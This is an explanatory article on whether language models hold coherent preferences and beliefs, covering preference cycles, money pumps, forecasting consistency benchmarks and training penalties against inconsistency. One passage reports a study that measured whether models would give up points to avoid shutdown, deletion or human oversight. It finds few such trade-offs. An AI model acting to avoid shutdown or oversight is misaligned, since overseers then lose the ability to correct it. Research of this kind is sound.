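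A curve can fail this test without containing a preference cycle, so the 40% figure is not the share of curves with cycles. A model whose rate falls from 90% to 85% fails the test but still prefers both versions to the alternative. A cycle requires the rate to fall from above 50% to below it. The models also ran at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, so repeating a question in the same order usually yields the same reply. A fall from 100% to 50% could then mean only that the answer has begun to depend on which option comes first.

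Real preference gaps could also cause falls. A model might have no preference between ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life, even after a small increase in the happiness. If it has to choose, the prompt's wording may tip the choice differently in each version. The choices would then look cyclic even though the model had no cyclic preferences. Letting the model decline to choose would help distinguish these cases, but the prompts allowed only A or B.

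The results by size do not follow the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed on 25.3% of curves, the middle one on 54.1% and the largest on 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a far less capable model, scored 60.0%. Both findings can be right, because a model may rarely cycle among very different outcomes and still handle small improvements badly.

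In the same study, a base version of GLM-4.5 passed on only 10.1% of curves, while the post-trained version without reasoning passed on 79.5%. The *Incoherent Values?* website cites this as support for the view that base models contain many possible characters and that post-training selects among them. If so, post-training makes preferences more coherent, whereas Song and colleagues found violations only after fine-tuning.

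The comparison may be unfair to the base model, though, because the researchers scored it by its token probabilities and the others by their answers. Token probabilities can change by tiny amounts, and any fall counts as a failure. Answers at temperature 0 tend to produce long flat stretches, which pass. The base model's curves were close to steadily rising. They scored 0.964 on a measure of how well a rising or falling curve fits them, higher than almost every other configuration.

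### Reasoning before choosing

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning. The table shows the share of curves that never fell and the share with a statistically detectable trend along the ladder.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
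| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning improved the first measure in five of the six models, with the largest gains in the GPT-5.4 family, but it reduced the share of curves with a trend in all six. A model that always prefers the ladder option, or always prefers the alternative, produces a flat curve, which never falls and has no trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence could therefore come from models accepting or rejecting the alternative more consistently, without following the ladder any better. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had notably flat curves.

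The improvement also varied by subject. With reasoning, the models' average pass rate was 89% on ladders about life and species but 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text, and argue that random error would have affected all subjects equally. But random error has more effect where options are close in value, so its effect could also vary by subject. These categories are also small, with four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

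Other evidence that reasoning helps comes from a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, described in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026). The study tested language models on the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the four conditions, including transitivity, under which someone's choices between gambles maximize expected utility. Violations were widespread, but there were substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. Reasoning could remove a cycle in Tversky's gambles because a model that calculates expected values before choosing will rank E first and A last, and answer every pair accordingly. The model in the Llama experiment could not do this because it answered in a single token.

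### Coherent preferences without trade-offs

A model can also seem incoherent because researchers wrongly assumed it cared about something. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and told them to maximize their points, which equaled the number they picked. In one version, picking 3 also led to the model's shutdown, at an intensity from 0 to 10. Other versions replaced shutdown with deletion, reduced computing power, restrictions on capabilities or human oversight, and one offered free time for picking 2. Each model answered 50 times at each intensity.

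Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only five showed what the researchers call meaningful preference coherence. These results are little evidence either way about preference cycles, because a model that picks 3 every time is following its instructions, and its choices fit a consistent ranking in which points matter and shutdown doesn't.

### Separating stable cycles from other effects

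A stable cycle should recur when the same question is repeated, when the options swap places and when harmless details of the wording change. The cycle in the Llama experiment did not meet the last condition. It appeared when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, but the model's answers about the same gambles in the other five formats gave no evidence of a cycle. Of the 11 violations across all six formats, six came from the format with percentages and a dollar sign, and none came from the one with fractions and a dollar sign.

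Giving a model a role in the prompt can also change how consistent its choices are. According to Andrews, one study found that telling a model to act as an expert, such as a biotechnologist or an economist, made its purchasing choices substantially less consistent. Andrews recommends keeping the same role throughout each set of questions, because a model's answers may differ between roles.

Song and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues both pool the two orders of the options in their main results. Pooling cancels a uniform preference for the first option, but a pooled rate of 50% could come from random answers or from always choosing the first option. The seeds and formats in the Llama experiment at least let readers check whether a cycle recurs. Chawla and colleagues' experiments rule out sampling noise better, but they keep the options in a fixed order, which can leave position bias in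 the results.

None of these studies compares a model's cycles with cycles in the reward that trained it. Researchers could do this using an open model with published preference data. They could fit an evaluator to that data, test both the evaluator and the model on the same triples, and see whether they cycle in the same direction. But a match could also come from text that influenced both.

### From inconsistent choices to lost money

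Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built money pumps that exploited language models' intransitive preferences. The pairwise tests described above only record separate choices. They don't give the model a holding, charge it for swaps or carry the result into the next offer.

Economists can estimate possible losses from purchases instead. Suppose a buyer faces two price lists and chooses between two baskets of fruit:

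| | Two apples and four oranges | Four apples and two oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, oranges $2 | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Apples $2, oranges $1 | $8 | $10 (bought) |

Each time, the buyer pays $10 for one basket when the other costs $8. A trader who bought the cheaper basket each time and sold the buyer the more expensive one would gain $2 per round and finish with the same stock. Andrews discusses indices that measure this kind of gain, and an older index that measures how much the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The older index is 0.8 in this example and 1 for a consistent buyer.

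Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four areas, including food and investments, and its average score on the older index was above 0.997 in each. People in comparable experiments scored lower. Andrews notes that the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. With two goods, any inconsistent set of purchases includes two that contradict each other, so such tests can't find a three-way cycle in which every pair of purchases is consistent. A trader could hardly have made money from GPT-3.5 in these tasks, but the result is only weak evidence about choices among options that differ in more ways.

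Whether a model can be exploited also depends on whether it has access to its earlier choices. Goldstein's argument applies when each question starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, a model that has chosen A over B and B over C has those choices in its context, and can keep A when offered C. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice. An agent that handles each purchase in a new conversation, with information about what it holds but not what it traded away, lacks this protection. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that had turned against them, and that short conversations would make this easier.

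## Training in which inconsistency costs reward

The third possible outcome of training on an incoherent reward is pressure toward coherence. The usual argument for this is based on the money pump, in which an agent that pays to go round a preference cycle ends up with less than one that stays put. If training rewards agents for what they end up with, it should favour the one that stays put, and more training should leave fewer habits that a trader could exploit.

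Writers on AI safety have often made a more ambitious version of this argument. They cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent risks following dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They argue that advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies, so they will act as expected-utility maximizers with one complete and consistent ranking of their options.

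### What the theorems establish

The theorems people cite for the ambitious version don't establish its first step. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which preferences fit expected utility, but it doesn't address losses. The classic theorem about guaranteed betting losses constrains an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

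Money-pump arguments rely on assumptions about how an agent chooses to connect its preferences with losses. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, for example, assume complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses by never taking an option worse than one it has turned down, so training could remove every loss and leave the preferences incomplete.

The same rule can make an agent with cyclic preferences refuse options it prefers, but a policy that refuses the swaps still keeps its money. The modest version of the argument therefore still holds for cycles, provided that training exposes the policy to loops of swaps that lower its reward.

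### When inconsistency costs nothing

An optimizer changes a policy only in response to the reward or loss it computes, so training discourages inconsistency only if inconsistency lowers the reward or raises the loss in some training situations. Ordinary training often includes no such situations.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives an example from next-word prediction. Suppose one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it. They write equally often, and each uses their own style 80% of the time and the other's style 20%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% in the first author's style and 20% in the second's. A trader could buy a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true for 20 cents in the second style and sell the same bet for 80 cents in the first, gaining 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

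More data wouldn't fix this, because the training loss never compares the model's answers in the two styles. Style is evidence about who is writing, so the model's behaviour is correct as a prediction of text. It becomes a problem when a user asks about the claim itself, because the answer then depends on which style the user happens to choose.

The three-judge panel is a harder case, because rewarding the policy for choosing the majority's favourite in each pair trains it to follow the cycle. If each such choice earns a reward of 1, a policy that follows the cycle earns 1 per question, while a consistent policy earns at most 2/3 on average.

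Trades with fees could reverse this. Suppose some training episodes ask one of the three questions, and the rest start the policy with A and offer it C, then B, then A, taking 0.1 off the reward for each swap. If policies treat each offer like the matching question, a cyclic policy loses 0.3 in every trading episode. A policy that ranks the options A, B, C loses nothing in those episodes, but gives up a third of the reward on the questions. The consistent policy does better only if more than about 53% of episodes are trading episodes. If the policy can tell the trades from the questions, it does best by answering the questions cyclically and refusing the trades.

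### Forecasts scored against outcomes

The closest evidence that training can reduce inconsistency comes from forecasting. A trader can exploit inconsistent forecasts with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit. If a model gives a 50% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, a trader who bets against both at those odds profits whether or not it rains.

These forecasts also do worse than they could under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 or 0):

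| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The inconsistency adds 0.005 to the penalty in either case. Scoring forecasts against outcomes therefore creates pressure toward coherence, even if nobody rewards consistency, but the pressure is weak. If it rains, raising the rain forecast from 50% to 60% would reduce the penalty by 0.09, 18 times as much.

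Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, with reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Other language models wrote about 52,000 of the questions from news articles, and 2,000 more came from the forecasting site Metaculus. On the news questions, the policy gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. If the answer's true chance of being right is θ, the expected reward is

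θ + 2θq − q²

which is highest when q equals θ. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the stated probabilities scored worse than always reporting zero confidence. The probabilities no longer affected the reward, so training had no reason to correct them.

To measure consistency, they used a benchmark from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. It contains long-range questions, on events up to 2028, and ten logical rules that the answers should follow. The score for each violation is the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker who quotes the model's probabilities. If a model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, the score is

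−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two events | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| An event and its logical consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
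| An event and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Chandak and colleagues claim a 44% improvement on this measure in their main text, but their detailed results give 15%, which matches the average of the ten checks. A second measure, based on how far the forecasts lie from those of a consistent random forecaster, improved by only 4%.

Consistency on negation got worse, even though negation is the simplest rule. The score after training is equivalent to giving an event 50% and its negation 74%, up from about 70% before training. The news questions asked for a name or a place, not yes or no, so the policy had little training on pairs of an event and its negation. That may partly explain the decline, but the experiment didn't test it.

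This is modest evidence for coherence pressure. It comes from one model, with no matched run in which inconsistency didn't lower reward, so other effects of the training could explain some of the change. The direction of the change fits Paleka and colleagues' finding across models that more accurate forecasters also tended to be more consistent. Consistency doesn't seem to improve accuracy as readily. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen consistency checks. It did better on those checks but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

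### Penalizing inconsistency directly

A developer could also subtract a penalty for inconsistency from the reward. Andrews proposes one for forecasts. The developer asks the model for the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of n related events and computes

L(p) = max over stakes b, min over outcomes, of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ)

where 1ᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 otherwise, and the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. A negative stake is a bet against the event. L(p) is the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked. In the rain example, the trader stakes a half against each forecast and gains 0.05 in any weather. The penalty is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the forecasts, and the developer can compute it without knowing what happened.

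For choices, Andrews suggests a penalty equal to one minus the older index of consistent purchases, which would be 0.2 for the buyer with the two fruit baskets. This index can miss an inconsistency when two baskets cost the same, but that almost never happens when prices are random. Andrews did not train a model with any of these penalties.

Andrews cites a separate 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on a related self-consistency loss. This reduced violations of the rule that a model's current forecast should equal the average it predicts for its forecasts after seeing more data. A trader can exploit violations of this rule too. According to a formula in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026), a model that gives an event a 50% probability now but predicts that its later forecasts will average 60% could lose about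 9% of its starting wealth to such a trader.

Removing such violations won't necessarily improve decisions, partly because some inconsistencies never change an action. Reason and colleagues studied models that choose which data to collect next. Formulas that are equivalent for a consistent model often led to different choices for an inconsistent one, but the harm from the disagreement depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

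### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on true and false factual statements in every run. In some runs, the policy also lost reward equal to the guaranteed profit a trader could make from its inconsistent probabilities. The trader could profit if the policy's probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't add up to 100%, or if the policy gave the same statement different probabilities in two question formats.

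Across four runs, the trader's median profit on new negation pairs was 0.003, compared with 0.331 in runs without the trader. But in two of the four runs, profit was low because the policy's probabilities stopped tracking the truth, and its accuracy on questions that required chaining facts together fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. The policy either gave everything a probability of 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

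A calibration term, which scores the probabilities assigned to statements with known truth values, mostly prevented this. The table shows the trader's guaranteed profit per unit staked on new statements, with the median for negation and the mean for formats.

| Training | Negation | Two question formats |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
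| Facts, calibration and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the trader's profit reduces the policy's reward, so they provide the comparison missing from Chandak and colleagues' experiment. Calibration alone did not reduce the difference between formats, but adding the trader cut it by more than two thirds. Factual accuracy was about the same with the trader (85%) as with training on facts only (83%).

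Training with the trader also made the model more consistent on a pattern the trader never exploited: if one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, then the first is higher than the third. Violations averaged 0.0036 in the base model, 0.020 after training on facts only, and 0.0015 after training with the trader. The experiment tested transitivity only in beliefs about the world, not in preferences.

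In another version, a small neural network had to find the profitable bets among decoys. It learned to put about 75% of its budget on the profitable ones, and the policy trained against it became about as consistent as the policy in the earlier version.

These results are promising but need independent confirmation. Dragonevskiy is the sole author, nobody has peer-reviewed the work, and most of the test statements used the same templates as the training ones. The method was also less stable on a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed. A small follow-up with other settings avoided this.

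### How exploitable forecasts remain

Most deployed models have had no training of this kind, and their forecasts remain exploitable. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, about a stock's return on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about 14 combinations of these, each in a separate session. A trader could guarantee between 0.002 and 0.199 per unit staked, depending on the model. The highest figure means that no consistent set of forecasts comes within 19 percentage points of every answer the model gave. (Nobody could actually trade at these prices, so the profits only measure inconsistency.)

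GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, gave the same answer 95% of the time when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, so random variation explains little of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Adding that the user felt optimistic, or had a gut feeling of 70%, could raise the trader's profit about tenfold.

The same model's forecasts were almost entirely consistent when all 14 questions were in one prompt. A training penalty needs to compare answers from separate prompts, because a policy that is consistent within one prompt may still be exploitable across several.

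Consistent forecasts would not guarantee consistent choices. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, 2025) had language models bet in a market and found that they often bet against their own beliefs about the outcome. Even models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task did this. Penalizing inconsistency in stated probabilities could therefore still leave an agent's trades exploitable.

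### A penalty on the panel's cycle

Training on outcomes encourages coherence because the outcomes are consistent. It either rains or it doesn't, so a policy that learns the right probability for each question separately ends up with coherent probabilities. With the panel's reward, learning the rewarded answer to each question separately leads to the cycle. The forecasting results therefore don't apply to an aggregated reward unless the developer also penalizes inconsistency.

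Over the three two-option questions, a cyclic policy earns 3 and a consistent one at most 2, so if the developer adds a penalty above 1 for a cycle, the best consistent policies earn more than a cyclic one. But only the three judges' rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) earn 2, and the reward doesn't favour any of them over the others. The choice among them can then be arbitrary, and the random seed or the starting model could determine which one the policy learns. In the example with trades, it depends on the starting option, because trades that start with A favour A, B, C, and trades that start with C favour C, A, B.

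The developer also has to define inconsistency for a policy that chooses at random. One option is to penalize only choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce. The probabilities of following the three majorities could then total as much as 2 without a penalty, and that total is also the policy's expected reward. A policy that follows each majority two thirds of the time would earn as much as one with a consistent ranking, but it would still usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

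It is unclear whether anyone has trained a policy against an adversary that offers money pumps. Dragonevskiy's trader is similar, but it bets against stated probabilities rather than offering swaps. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper built money pumps for language models and, according to Andrews, reduced the models' vulnerability by post-processing their outputs.

Training against money pumps would need a counterpart to the calibration term. If only fees affected the reward, the best policy would refuse every swap, including good ones, just as a forecaster can avoid being exploited by the trader by answering 50% to everything. The developer would also have to reward the policy for what it ends up holding, but the panel's votes don't provide scores for those holdings.
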